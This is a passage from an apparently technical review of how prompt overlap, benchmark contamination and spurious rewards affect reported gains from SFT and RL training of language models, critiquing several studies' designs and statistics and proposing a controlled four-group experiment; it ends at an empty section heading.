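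Lin and colleagues used SFT to train a Qwen model to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". The model solved 98% of puzzles with those commands but none when the prompt specified numbers or letters instead. When the prompt specified numbers but the scoring program accepted only the old commands, the model solved 93%, so it could still play but was ignoring the instruction. Varying the command names during SFT raised success with unfamiliar names to 84–92%, compared with 55–76% for RL.

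These results may be somewhat optimistic, because Lin and colleagues used the test results to pick the best checkpoint of each model. Still, they show that the wording of prompts can have a large effect. If an overlap study worded its instructions differently in SFT and RL, the wording would be another confounder. The Lean experiment avoided this by using the same instructions throughout.

Hou and colleagues began with the same prompts for SFT and RL, but RL had eight answers to each and SFT had one. SFT on answers written by the RL-trained model gave an average of 38.7 on general reasoning, against 43.8 for RL. They then matched the number of answers in steps:

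- One correct answer for each prompt that RL had solved at least once gave about 10,000 examples. General reasoning improved although the set was smaller than before.
- As many correct answers per prompt as RL had produced made 39,623 examples and closed most of the gap.
- Adding 98,641 wrong answers, to match RL's total, brought the score to 43.7.

SFT on the full quantity of answers from Qwen3-14B, a larger model, reached only 36.7, so matching the quantity did not make up for the different source. The answers that worked best came from a model already trained with RL. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can transfer most of RL's benefit given enough of that model's answers, not that RL was unnecessary.

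Part of the original 5.1-point gap may reflect how answers were scored rather than how well the models reasoned. Without two of the twelve tests, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, the gap shrinks to 1.6 points. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing should get about 10% right, but the model trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per prompt scored 1.1%. A score that far below chance suggests that the scoring program often failed to recognise the model's answers.

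Splitting data by difficulty can also change its subject matter. In *DeReason*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate science and maths questions from 1 to 5 by how much reasoning they required. They used the easier questions for SFT and those rated 4 or 5 for RL. The average score on four tests was 43.8, compared with 42.9 when RL used randomly chosen questions and 41.8 with SFT alone. But maths made up roughly 78% of the questions at level 4 and 96% at level 5, while the easier levels covered subjects such as history and biology. The 0.9-point advantage over random selection could therefore come from the difficulty of the RL questions or from their larger share of maths. It could also be due to chance, since Hu and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

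Their recipe has no prompt overlap between the two stages. Comparing it with a recipe that reuses prompts would change overlap, difficulty and subject at once.

### A design with four groups of prompts

Researchers also need a run on new prompts before they can blame overlap for a disappointing result. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to diagnose faults in AI training jobs. On a set of hard tasks, SFT on 1,200 worked examples raised the average score from 30.9 to 82.8 on a 100-point scale. GRPO then added 0.22 points (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51).

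Full overlap may not be why RL was useless here, even though the RL prompts presumably came from the same 1,200 tasks. The SFT model also tended to repeat its mistakes on tasks it had never trained on. Of the 160 hard tasks it had not completely solved, 95 got the same score in all three attempts. New prompts might therefore have given GRPO just as little to learn from.

A better overlap experiment would start with all the available prompts in one pool. The experimenter would first remove test questions and group near-duplicates, so that two versions of a problem get the same assignment. They would then sort the prompts by source and by difficulty before SFT and, within each combination of the two, randomly assign every prompt to SFT only, RL only, both stages or neither.

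With the data sizes of the Lean experiment and a pool of 38,000 prompts, the groups could look like this:

| Condition | SFT only | RL only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% overlap | 20,000 | 16,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 30% overlap | 15,200 | 11,200 | 4,800 | 6,800 |
| 100% overlap | 4,000 | 0 | 16,000 | 18,000 |
| 100% overlap, 36,000 distinct prompts | 20,000 | 0 | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The conditions in the first three rows can share an SFT checkpoint, as in the original experiment. The last row separates the effect of overlap from that of the number of distinct prompts. Its RL stage uses the same 16,000 prompts as the run with 0% overlap, and each run uses 36,000 distinct prompts in total, but in the last row SFT has already covered the RL prompts. If RL still adds almost nothing there, a shortage of distinct prompts can't be the reason.

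This extra condition needs its own SFT stage, with 36,000 worked examples instead of 20,000. Keeping two epochs would make SFT 80% longer. Keeping the length the same would allow only about 1.1 epochs, so the model would train on each prompt roughly once instead of twice, which might weaken the effect of overlap. Under either option, the extra examples could also make the SFT model better and leave RL less room for improvement, so the experimenter should compare final scores as well as the gains from RL.

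A check that needs less compute would keep the original SFT checkpoint and run RL on only 1,600 new prompts for ten epochs. This takes the same number of rollouts as one epoch on 16,000 prompts but uses 21,600 distinct prompts in total, close to the 20,000 at full overlap. A large gain would mean a small number of new prompts is enough, but a small gain would be hard to interpret because ten epochs on the same prompts could saturate their rewards as well.

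The experimenter should test every model on the 2,000 prompts that are in the "neither" group in every condition. These prompts come from the same sources and difficulty bands as the training data, so the test measures generalisation to new problems of the same kind. With 2,000 problems, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is at most 1.6 percentage points, and lower if the experimenter compares the models problem by problem. Outside tests such as PutnamBench would show whether the effect extends to other kinds of problem.

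The 30% condition would also allow a comparison within a single run. Because prompts are assigned at random to "both" or "RL only", any sizeable difference between the two groups' average reward at the start of RL must be due to SFT.

### How many training runs

The experimenter should repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds, drawing new groups each time, so that the result doesn't depend on one particular split. They should first compare conditions that share an SFT checkpoint, then average the differences over seeds. This removes much of the variation between SFT runs.

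Three seeds may be too few to compare two conditions reliably. *PRIOR* (2026) compared two sets of SFT data with three complete runs each. After GRPO, accuracy averaged 69.58% with one set and 67.47% with the other, and the standard deviations were 0.19 and 1.08 points. The first set was ahead in all three runs. But a t-test that allows for unequal variances gives a p-value of about 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, because three runs are too few to estimate precisely how much scores vary.

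Scores varied less in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which repeated RL on programming problems with three seeds. The standard deviation was about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and at most 0.5 for a 32-billion-parameter one. If the Lean model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two conditions must exceed 2.3 points to be significant with three independent runs each, or 1.5 points with five. Three runs per condition would therefore be enough to confirm a gap of around 10 points between 0% and 100% overlap. The gap between 0% and 30% was at most 2.8 points in semantic pass@1, so settling whether a little overlap does harm would take at least five runs per condition.

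It also helps to decide beforehand what would count as a result. Sagtani and Garg wrote down their hypotheses, statistical tests and the wording of their conclusions before the main run. They would call a gain of less than about a point "modest but measurable" if its confidence interval excluded zero, and they reserved strong language for effects of at least 5 points. They also set aside some tasks and did not look at them until the end. All their training and testing cost $8.69 in computing, but they used only one training seed. An overlap experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model would cost considerably more, but a smaller model and a task with automatic checking would be enough to test whether overlap still has an effect when the number of distinct prompts is equal.

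## What happens when RL trains on the test questions themselves

If some test questions are also in the training data, the reported score mixes the model's accuracy on questions it has seen with its accuracy on questions it hasn't. If f is the fraction of the test that the model has seen,

score = f × accuracy on seen questions + (1 − f) × accuracy on unseen questions

Suppose a model was trained on 30% of a test's questions and gets 80% of those right, but only 50% of the others. Its score is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 50, or 59%. If the two groups of questions are equally hard, the model would have scored 50% without the leak, so the leak added 9 points.

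Reporting the 80% and the 50% separately removes the distortion only if the seen questions are as hard as the unseen ones, because only then is 50% the score the model would have got on a clean test. If the seen questions are so easy that the model would have got 80% of them right without training on them, the leak has added nothing. The correct score for the whole test is then 59%, and the 50% understates it by 9 points.

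*A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) reports separate scores for matched and unmatched test questions for a 7-billion-parameter maths model trained on its own answers to a large collection of questions. In MATH-500, a popular 500-question subset of the MATH test, 67 questions matched training questions, including some where only the numbers differed. The model got 66.6% of the matched questions right and 64.8% of the others, or 65.0% overall. If both groups were equally hard, the leak added 0.2 points to the overall score. With only 67 matched questions, the standard error of the 1.8-point gap is up to 6 points, but an error of that size would change the leak's estimated effect on the overall score by less than one point.

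Leaked test questions inflate a score more when the model does much better on questions it has trained on than on new ones. For RL, that difference may be small.

### Training on the test on purpose

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained some models on a benchmark's training questions and others directly on its test questions, then compared their scores on the test. They call the models trained on the test "oracles" and define the Oracle Performance Gap as

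gap = (oracle's test accuracy − ordinary model's test accuracy) / oracle's test accuracy

The gap is relative. If the oracle scores 60% and the ordinary model 45%, the difference is 15 points but the gap is 25%.

They used two Qwen2.5 models that had already had general instruction training. Besides MATH and GSM8K, they used HeadQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from Spanish medical exams, and DeepScaler, a collection of about 40,000 competition maths problems. RL used GRPO for five epochs, with five rollouts per prompt and a reward for a correct final answer. It started directly from the Qwen models, so the experiment doesn't involve SFT–RL overlap. The table gives pass@1 on the test questions, in per cent:

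| Benchmark | Model size | Untrained | RL on training questions | RL on test questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3B | 62.2 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 0.3 |
| | 7B | 68.8 | 74.8 | 74.4 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K | 3B | 83.0 | 87.5 | 88.9 | 1.5 |
| | 7B | 88.4 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 0.7 |
| DeepScaler | 3B | 33.4 | 35.1 | 34.9 | −0.8 |
| | 7B | 35.7 | 44.7 | 42.6 | −5.1 |
| HeadQA | 3B | 55.0 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 0.9 |
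| | 7B | 52.2 | 75.1 | 75.6 | 0.7 |

On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse after training on the test questions than after training on other questions. The difference is only two questions if the test has 500, which fits the fact that all the MATH scores are multiples of 0.2%. Its standard error is about 2.8 points without pairing the results by question, so a real advantage of a few points could easily go unnoticed. The eight comparisons are more informative together, and on average the models trained on the test questions lead by less than 0.1 points.

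Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with another RL algorithm, a Llama model, and tests of medicine, logic and general question answering. The oracle scored higher in all twelve of these comparisons, by 0.07 to 0.95 points. Training on the test questions may therefore have a small but real advantage over training on the full set of other questions.

### The SFT gap

SFT gave much larger gaps. These are the scores for the 7-billion-parameter model, again in per cent:

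| Benchmark | Untrained | SFT on training questions, answers only | SFT on training questions, with reasoning | SFT on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 23.6 | 42.0 | 64.2 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 19.7 | 75.4 | 79.0 |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 12.6 | 23.5 | 36.8 |

For MATH, Chen and colleagues report an SFT gap of 34.6%, which is (64.2 − 42.0)/64.2. The ordinary model in this calculation was trained on step-by-step reasoning from a teacher model. With the model trained on bare answers instead, the gap would be 63%. On GSM8K the SFT gap is only 4.7%, so SFT doesn't always depend heavily on seeing the exact questions.

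The contrast with RL is harder to interpret because every SFT model in the table scored below the untrained model on MATH. Training on the test questions made up for most of the damage from SFT. These results don't establish how much a leak would inflate the score of a model that SFT had improved.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, provide a better comparison, because their SFT did help. They put half of the questions from six benchmarks into the training data, alongside clean data, at either the SFT stage or the RL stage. The table gives the average pass@1 on the six benchmarks:

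| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean SFT | 38.4 | 33.3 |
| SFT with test questions | 47.2 | 40.7 |
| Clean SFT, then clean RL | 40.5 | 35.4 |
| Clean SFT, then RL with test questions | 39.7 | 37.6 |

Including test questions in the SFT data raised Qwen's score by 8.8 points and Llama's by 7.4. Including them in the RL data had no consistent effect, lowering Qwen's score by 0.8 points and raising Llama's by 2.2. The RL runs were short, though, and longer ones might have shown a larger effect.

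### Equal numbers of questions

The test sets in the experiment by Chen and colleagues were much smaller than the training sets, so they also ran RL on parts of the training data. They write that the gap stayed low at every size, but their scores suggest otherwise:

| Benchmark | Model size | Untrained | RL on 10% of training questions | RL on 20% | RL on all | RL on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
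| GSM8K | 3B | 83.0 | 82.7 | 83.5 | 87.5 | 88.9 |
| | 7B | 88.4 | 90.1 | 89.6 | 91.1 | 91.8 |
| MATH | 3B | 62.2 | 60.8 | 62.0 | 64.2 | 64.4 |
| | 7B | 68.8 | 70.8 | 70.4 | 74.8 | 74.4 |

A fifth of the GSM8K training set is about 1,500 questions, slightly more than the 1,319 in the test set. RL on that many training questions raised the smaller model's score by 0.5 points, while RL on the test questions raised it by 5.8. This difference of 5.3 points is about four standard errors. For the larger model, the difference is 2.2 points, or about two standard errors. Across all four benchmarks and both models, models trained with RL on 10% of the training questions scored an average of 3.4 points lower than those trained on the test questions.

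So at roughly equal numbers of questions, RL on the test questions did have an advantage. It disappears when the ordinary model trains on the whole training set, which has several times as many questions. The near-zero gap means that RL on many other questions can be as good as RL on the test questions. It doesn't mean that RL learns nothing specific from a test question. (These are single runs, and on MATH the differences are only a little over one standard error.)

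Test questions that slip into a large training set may not matter much, because they add little to what RL can learn from the rest, as Wang and colleagues also found. A team with only a few hundred RL prompts has more reason to worry.

### Why the test questions may add so little

One possible reason is that the model can't learn much from a single question through RL, since it never trains on a written solution. GRPO also needs both successes and failures on a question, so RL on the test questions can help directly only with those the model solves some of the time.

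Even when RL trains on the test questions, the model improves slowly on some of them. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes hard prompts that the model occasionally solves but barely improves on, even when RL trains on them. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) finds that the model does improve on such prompts, at about a third of the usual rate. According to *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), RL mostly raises the reward on problems that are already easy for the model. Training on other questions might well improve the model just as much on those easy problems.

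*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tested whether training on specific questions improves scores on those questions by splitting MATH-500 at random and running RL on one half. The models' scores on the two halves were nearly identical. Random halves are equally hard on average, so the comparison between seen and unseen questions is fair. But the training didn't use the correct answers, so the leak was milder than in the experiments above.

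RL does leave some trace of the particular questions it trains on. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) found that a model's answers to prompts from its RL data become more alike than its answers to new prompts. Answers can become more alike without being right more often, so the effect on scores may still be small.

Another possible reason is that the training and test questions are so similar, like the clips problem with 48 friends and with 52, that training on one set leaves little to gain from training on the other. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) created MATH-500 by drawing 500 questions at random from the MATH test set and moving the other 4,500 into its training data. A random split like this puts each question in only one set, but both sets contain the same kinds of question.

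*LARK* (2026) reports 31 near-matches between MATH-500 and a pool of training problems. Some used the same algebraic template with different constants, and others asked for a different quantity in the same set-up. The paper doesn't count them as contamination because the answers differ. But if the benefit of training on test questions comes mainly from practising their templates, a model trained on these near-matches has already had most of that benefit.

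If a model learns little from individual questions during RL, a leak in the RL data does little harm, and the test score is still good evidence of general skill. If the training and test questions follow the same few templates, the score may measure skill at those templates, even if no test questions leaked.

### Did the models already know the test?

The third explanation is that the original models had already trained on the test. The "unseen" questions would then not be new to either model, and RL on the test would add little. Chen and colleagues reply that both RL models clearly beat the model without RL training, so the result must reflect what RL taught them.

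This rules out a model that already recalled every leaked answer perfectly, since it would have had no room to improve, but not one that had memorised answers and often failed to produce them. RL on any maths questions could make such a model produce them more reliably, and both RL models would then improve by similar amounts. There is evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen MATH-500, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) that even RL with random rewards can make it retrieve memorised answers.

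The untrained model's score may also be too low. Chen and colleagues measured 68.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH, but *A Model Can Help Itself* gives 73.6% for the same model on MATH-500. With the higher figure as the baseline, RL on the training questions would have added 1.2 points instead of 6.0. If RL hardly changed the model, it would be unsurprising that two versions of RL gave the same score.

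The HeadQA results also look odd, because the untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 3-billion-parameter one. RL on 10% of the training questions then raised the larger model's score by 20 points. This suggests that much of the gain came from learning to answer in the expected format, which a model could learn equally well from training or test questions. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) likewise finds that several widely cited RL gains shrink or disappear when the compared models get the same prompts, number of attempts and version of the test.

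Prior knowledge of MATH-500 can't easily explain the whole pattern, because the gap was also small for Llama and on tests outside mathematics. Ruling it out would require questions written after the models' pre-training data was collected.

### How an average hides differences in difficulty

Chen and colleagues also looked for weaknesses that ordinary test scores miss. For one experiment, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort MATH problems into five levels of difficulty. They then trained a separate model on each level and tested every model on questions from all five levels. These are the results for three of the 7-billion-parameter models, in per cent:

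| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 95.5 | 87.5 | 76.5 | 74.0 | 52.0 | 77.1 |
| RL on level 1 | 97.0 | 90.0 | 78.0 | 76.0 | 52.0 | 78.6 |
| RL on level 5 | 94.5 | 91.0 | 78.0 | 73.0 | 64.0 | 80.1 |

The two trained models differ by 12 points on the hardest questions but by only 1.5 points on average, because the level 1 model is better on levels 1 and 4. The average also depends on how many questions the test has at each level. If 35% of questions were at level 1, 25% at level 2, 20% at level 3, 15% at level 4 and 5% at level 5, the level 1 model would lead by half a point. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting scores for each level separately.

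However, the level 5 model trained on the level 5 questions in this table, so its score on them is contaminated. Chen and colleagues also trained models on each level and tested them on new questions. On new level 5 questions, the model trained on that level scored 52.5%, against 50.0% for the untrained model. A gain of 12 points on familiar questions but 2.5 points on new ones would suggest that the model learned something specific to its training questions.

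For the smaller model, by contrast, RL on level 5 raised the score by 3 points on the questions it had trained on and by 25 points on new ones. Such differences are very uncertain because the new test seems to have had only 40 questions per level (all its scores are multiples of 2.5%). The researchers also chose each model's best checkpoint by its score on the new test, which could have inflated the gains.

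Chen and colleagues also conclude that training on harder problems generalises better, but they tested each model on different difficulty levels. They averaged each model's accuracy over the four levels it had not trained on, so the model trained on level 1 was tested on the four hardest levels and the model trained on level 5 on the four easiest. The average rises from 74.0% for the level 1 model to 84.1% for the level 5 model. The untrained model's average over the same levels also rises, from 72.5% to 83.4%.

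Subtracting the untrained model's score removes most of the trend:

| Training level | Average on the other four levels | Untrained model, same levels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0 | 72.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 78.9 | 77.3 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 80.0 | 77.9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 84.1 | 83.4 | 0.8 |

The model trained on the hardest problems gained the least on other levels. But training on levels 4 and 5 gave the best averages on the small test with new questions, so hard problems may still have some advantage. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) finds that training on only easy or only hard data generalises poorly to other levels.

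### Unfamiliar topics and altered rules

If RL mainly teaches a model to handle familiar kinds of question, its benefit should shrink as the test questions become less like the training data. To test this, Chen and colleagues used a program to represent about 45,000 maths problems as points, with problems of similar meaning close together. They ran RL on 2,000 problems from the middle of one cluster, then tested the model on five sets of 80 other problems, each set further from the training data than the last.

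| Gain over the untrained model, in points | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

Both models' gains fall at every step and end below zero. One would expect this if the training and test questions in ordinary benchmarks were nearly the same in kind. With 80 problems per set, however, the standard error of each gain could be as high as 8 points. The steady decline is suggestive, but the claim that RL makes the model worse on distant problems rests on differences of two or three problems.

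In the last test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote MATH problems so that each stated a false mathematical rule, and an answer counted as correct only if it followed that rule. One problem puts addition and subtraction before multiplication and division, and asks for the value of (3x − 2)/(x − 2) at x = 0. Under this rule, the numerator is 3 × (0 − 2) = −6 and the denominator is −2, so the answer is 3. The model being tested used the normal order and answered 1.

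The larger RL model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on the altered ones, and the smaller model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models recite what they have memorised instead of reasoning. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 95% solvable, so unsolvable problems explain only a small part of the drop.

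The conclusion is too strong because the larger model still followed the false rule in about four out of ten problems. Ignoring an instruction that contradicts everything else a model has learned is also different from recalling the answer to a test question. Chen and colleagues didn't test the untrained models on the altered problems, so the drop could have been just as large before RL.

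## Test questions leaked before RL and how RL brings the leak to light

RL can raise a model's score on leaked questions without training on any of them, if the questions were in the pre-training text and RL makes the model better at recalling the answers. Suppose 30% of a test leaked this way. Before RL, the model gets 50% of the leaked questions right and 40% of the others, so it scores 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 40, or 43%. After RL on unrelated problems, it gets 90% of the leaked questions right and still 40% of the others. Its score rises by 12 points to 55%, although it is no better at new questions.

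### A planted leak

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, measured this by leaking two tests on purpose. They continued pre-training four small base models (Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion) on 25 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. For one version of each model, they scattered five copies of the GSM8K test and of MBPP, a test of short Python programming tasks, over the first 2 billion tokens. They added no test questions to the data for the other, clean version. They then ran either SFT or GRPO on both versions, using the separate training questions that come with each test, so this stage leaked no test questions.

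The leaked model's score jumped when training reached the test questions, but by the end of pre-training it had sunk back almost to the level of its clean twin. Checking the base model's score would therefore not have revealed the leak. SFT and GRPO both brought the advantage back. The leaked models then beat their twins by more than 2 points, and up to about 4, on both tests, except for the smallest Qwen model, whose lead on GSM8K after SFT was smaller. If GRPO raised a clean twin's score by 10 points, for example, it would raise the leaked model's by 12 to 14, and anyone comparing scores before and after RL would credit the whole gain to RL.

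A leaked model might also be better in general, since test questions are good training data. To separate the two effects, Kocyigit and Yildirim compared the twins on GSMPlus as well, a test that consists of edited GSM8K questions. They call the result the contamination-gap difference:

Δ(test) = leaked model's score − clean twin's score

d = Δ(GSM8K) − Δ(GSMPlus)

If the leaked model leads by 4 points on GSM8K and by 1 on GSMPlus, d is 3, and those 3 points are specific to the leaked questions. If it leads by 4 on both, d is zero, and the extra training data seem to have improved the model more broadly.

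After SFT, the leaked models were ahead on the leaked tests but had almost no lead on GSMPlus or on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems. After GRPO, they led on all of these tests, but by less on GSMPlus and HumanEval. Larger models had a larger d than smaller models after SFT but a smaller d after GRPO, in some cases below zero.

### How far the planted leak can be trusted

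The error bars on these gaps are wide. Kocyigit and Yildirim calculate 95% confidence intervals from the number of test questions, treating the twins' scores as independent. With 1,319 questions and accuracy near 50%, the interval extends 3.8 points either way, so a lead of 2 to 4 points on GSM8K is barely significant at best for any single model. The same formula gives almost 11 points either way for HumanEval. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs, and each gap comes from one pair of twins.

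The consistency of the results is better evidence than any single gap. If the leak had no effect, a GSM8K lead above 2 points would appear by chance in about one comparison in seven, but it appeared in seven of eight. Although the eight comparisons are not fully independent, because SFT and GRPO started from the same twins, they give fairly good support to the claim that the leak's effect returns after further training. The claim about model size is weaker, because it rests on two models from each of two families.

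Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that GRPO's broader benefit comes from the high quality and the format of the leaked data. They inserted the leaked questions in exactly the form used for evaluation, ending with the phrase "Let's think step by step." Their SFT data used the same form, so both twins handled it well after SFT. Their GRPO prompts had a different layout, with tags around the reasoning and the answer. The leaked model's extra training on the evaluation format may therefore have mattered more after GRPO, and it would help on any test in that format. But this doesn't explain why the same extra training gave almost no advantage before GRPO.

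The lead on GSMPlus might not reflect general skill either, because a model that remembers a GSM8K question may find an edited version of it easier. HumanEval doesn't have this problem, but it is too small to be conclusive.

A real leak could also behave differently. The leaked questions might be paraphrased, repeated hundreds of times or spread across all of pre-training, and the models people use are far larger than 4 billion parameters.

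### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

Wu and colleagues found signs of a leak in Qwen2.5, the model family used in much of the research on RL for mathematics. They gave models the first 60% of each test problem and counted how often each model wrote the rest word for word. One MATH-500 prompt stopped after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B continued with the original question, whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then solved it correctly. A model could not work out the missing words through mathematical skill.

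| Problems completed exactly from the first 60% (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two tests are newer than the Qwen2.5 models, and the ability disappears on them. This is strong evidence that the pre-training data contained the text of many MATH-500 problems.

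Wu and colleagues also counted correct final answers to the truncated problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 53.6% right and Llama-3.1-8B got 2.4%, but this comparison exaggerates the difference, because Llama-3.1-8B got only 1.6% right even with the full problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which can follow the task, got 15.0% of the truncated problems right, so some of them can be solved or guessed, but far fewer than half.

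The newer Qwen3 models show the same pattern. The 8-billion-parameter base model completed 32.0% of MATH-500 problems exactly, but the post-trained version completed only 5.8%. Post-training can therefore make a leak harder to detect through exact completion, even as the leak becomes more visible in scores.

### Random rewards as a control

Running RL with rewards that carry no information about the answer can show how much of a gain comes from what the model already had. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Spurious Rewards*, using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a large set of maths problems. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before RL.

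| A rollout earns reward if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | +29.1 |
| its answer is the one the original model gave most often | +27.1 |
| its answer matches a particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| a coin flip comes up heads | +21.4 |
| it puts an answer in a box, right or wrong | +13.8 |

In the clips problem, five of eight rollouts are correct. If a coin flip decides each reward, it might reward two correct rollouts and two wrong ones. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are then both 0.5, so each rewarded rollout has an advantage of +1 and each of the others −1. The advantages sum to −1 for the five correct rollouts and +1 for the three wrong ones, so this update happens to favour wrong answers. The opposite result is just as likely, and on average the two cancel. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that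 if the rewards are independent of everything the model does, training would proceed in the same way whichever answers were correct.

Random rewards can't teach the model which answers are right. If they produce most of the gain that correct rewards do, much of that gain may come from something the model could already do on this test. The model may be recalling leaked answers, so such a gain is a warning sign. But the gain would also appear if RL made the model write its answers in a form that the scoring program recognises, or use a method it already knew but often didn't use.

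The results on newer questions are consistent with a leak. On AIME 2024, correct rewards added 15.3 points and random rewards added 10.2. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the model's training data was collected, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each year has only 30 questions, so these figures are uncertain by several points.

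### Clean arithmetic

Wu and colleagues wanted a larger test that could not have leaked, so they wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that makes up arithmetic problems. It starts from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes made from them. To build a problem with several steps, it joins two shorter expressions with a randomly chosen operation (addition, subtraction, multiplication or division). There are 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. One with five steps is

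45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81² = 8586.00036544592

Models almost never get every digit right, so a pass/fail reward would nearly always be zero. The reward is instead

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 8586 to the problem above earns almost 1. An answer of 8600 earns about 0.5, since it is off by more than 1 but by only 0.2% in relative terms.

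They ran GRPO on 700 problems and tested on 300 others, with separate runs for five-step and ten-step problems. The table compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B's results on these problems with its results on MATH-500.

| Reward | MATH-500 (probably leaked) | RandomCalculation (clean) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Large gain | Steady gain, above the original model's best of 16 attempts |
| Random | Clear gain | Unstable, with small gains at five steps that fade at ten |
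| For a common wrong answer | Clear gain | No reliable gain |

Rewarding wrong answers instead of correct ones quickly destroyed the model's performance on the arithmetic problems. Random rewards improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct little or not at all on MATH-500 and made it worse on RandomCalculation.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the gains from random rewards on MATH-500. They argue that if the gains came from Qwen's strength in mathematics, random rewards would also have helped on the clean problems in RandomCalculation. This doesn't quite follow, because the two benchmarks differ in more than contamination. MATH-500 covers algebra, geometry and other subjects and has short answers, whereas RandomCalculation requires long chains of arithmetic with many decimal places. A habit that RL strengthens could help on MATH-500 but not on RandomCalculation. A better test would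 run RL with random rewards on a contaminated model and a matching clean one, as Kocyigit and Yildirim did with correct rewards.

### A starting score that was too low

A simpler explanation for part of the gain on MATH-500 is that the chat template lowers the model's starting score. The template marks who is speaking, but a base model like Qwen2.5-Math-7B has had no training in conversation. Wu and colleagues measured its score on MATH-500 as 50.6% with the template and 72.2% without. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, the model started at 49.4%, and random rewards raised it to 70.8%, slightly below the score without a template. Correct rewards raised it to 78.5%, which is a gain of 29.1 points over the starting score but only 6.3 points over 72.2%.

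Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found the same problem in most of the seven widely shared RL papers they examined. The scores these papers reported for models before RL were well below those in official releases or standardised evaluations. In several cases, the model after RL scored lower than the original model did when properly measured. Better prompts, sampling settings and answer parsing would have produced much of the improvement without any training.

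This doesn't rule out a leak, because the template also suppressed recall. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 20.2% of the truncated MATH-500 problems correctly with the template, compared with 53.6% without it. RL that gets the model used to the template could restore both its ordinary skill and its access to leaked answers, and the 72.2% may itself be inflated.

### Evidence from inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall using perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards for wrong answers, the perplexity of the correct answers to MATH-500 fell, while that of the full text, including the questions, rose. In Llama and OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, both rose. On LiveMathBench, perplexity stayed high for Qwen too. Qwen had become worse at predicting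 maths text in general but better at producing the MATH-500 answers, as one would expect if it were recalling them.

They also copied internal activations from the model after RL into the original model, one layer at a time. Copying activations from layers 18 to 20 was enough to recover many of the correct answers in Qwen but not in Llama. They could raise or lower the model's accuracy on the contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening certain neurons in those layers.

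The way they chose questions for these experiments has a weakness. They treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards. For some of those questions, the model may simply have learned to answer in the right format, so the layers they found could be involved in more than recall. On LiveMathBench, their clean comparison, accuracy also rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attribute this to format.

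### Explanations without a leak

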